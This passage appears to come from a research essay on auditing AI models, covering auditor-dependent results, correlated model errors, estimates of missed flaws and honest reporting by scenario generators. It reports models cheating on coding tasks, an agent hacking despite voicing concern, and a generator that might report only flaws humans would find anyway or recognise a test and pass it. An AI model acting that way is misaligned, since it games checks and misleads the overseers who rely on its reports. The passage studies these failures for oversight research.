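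An audit's result can also depend on which model does the auditing. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had two models audit the same two targets for cheating on impossible coding tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. The targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but both stayed near the bottom of the scale when GPT-5.6 Sol was. A developer who used only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that the targets hardly cheated. Giving the auditors a short summary of a related benchmark raised the scores, but giving them records of the targets' past behaviour did not when the researchers framed the cheating differently.

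Slater and colleagues also had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from their comparison on harmful obedience, because safeguards blocked it from auditing for that behavior under two of the three conditions. Safeguards can block the most dangerous scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues also found, which makes it harder to rely on a generator that has passed its own safety checks.

### Whether several generators would help

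Suppose each generator misses 30 per cent of flaws. If their misses were independent, three generators together would miss only 2.7 per cent. But if 20 per cent of flaws are ones that no generator can find, adding generators won't bring the missed share below 20 per cent.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If that trend continues, independent generators will be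 hardest to find when models are most capable, which is when people most need them. However, all three studies measured wrong answers to given questions, and models that give the same wrong answers could still invent different situations.

*AuditBench* contains some evidence that they could. The agent that could only chat identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found models that gave in to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An agent that could chat and also had summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditing tool, succeeded in 37 and 41 attempts respectively. Each approach found behaviours that the other missed. But the agent with the summaries did slightly worse overall, because it relied on them and explored less for itself. Auditors should therefore work separately and combine their findings only at the end.

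An auditor's independence also has to extend beyond who hires it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit by its least independent part. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets the lowest grade if it runs on the model it is auditing and reads only the audited system's own records about itself. The paper separates this grade from coverage, because an entirely independent auditor still finds only what it was built to look for.

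The overlap between two generators could give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each generator finds 20 flaws, and 10 of them are the same. If the searches were independent, each found about half of all the flaws, so the total should be about 40. The generators have found 30 between them, which leaves about 10. If they share 19 flaws instead, the estimated total is about 21, all of which they have found, so the search looks complete. But a shared blind spot can also produce strong overlap, so high agreement between similar generators may not mean that few flaws remain.

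### Noticing an ambiguity and reporting it

Developers can withhold tools from a generator and read what it writes, so they don't need to trust it with power, but they do need it to report the revealing cases it knows about. A participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's tank detector made a similar point, arguing that even a moderately sophisticated system could work out what was going on, for instance by predicting what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new picture. The hard part would then be motivating the system to ask.

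The reply accepted this but raised the problem that, as with Soares's system, the learner may have to make equally ambiguous inferences before it can model its users. Earlier, easier conclusions can guide later ones, but someone has to consider carefully how this bootstrapping works and how far to trust the conclusions it starts from.

Language models have made the problem of order less severe, because they learn a great deal about people from text before anyone trains them to behave well. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that motivation is now the larger difficulty. In 64 runs of one task, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about making up data in 47 runs but about hacking in only 2, and in both of those it hacked anyway. When the researchers asked agents to reflect afterwards on a different task, the agents recognized that they had cheated and that it was wrong. The agents could apply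 the standard when asked, but they rarely raised it themselves.

Training a generator to report revealing cases creates a new inductive ambiguity. People can reward only the reports they are able to check, so the goals "report every revealing case" and "report the revealing cases that people would discover anyway" fit the rewards equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior when the generator knows about a flaw and believes that nobody else does.

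Researchers could build a small-scale version of that situation. One team could plant a flaw in a model and let the generator learn of it in a way that seems accidental, while a second team checks whether the generator's scenarios expose the flaw. The test needs no system stronger than the generator, and a failure would do no damage. But it covers only flaws that people know how to plant, and a generator that recognizes the test could pass it whichever of the two goals it has learned.
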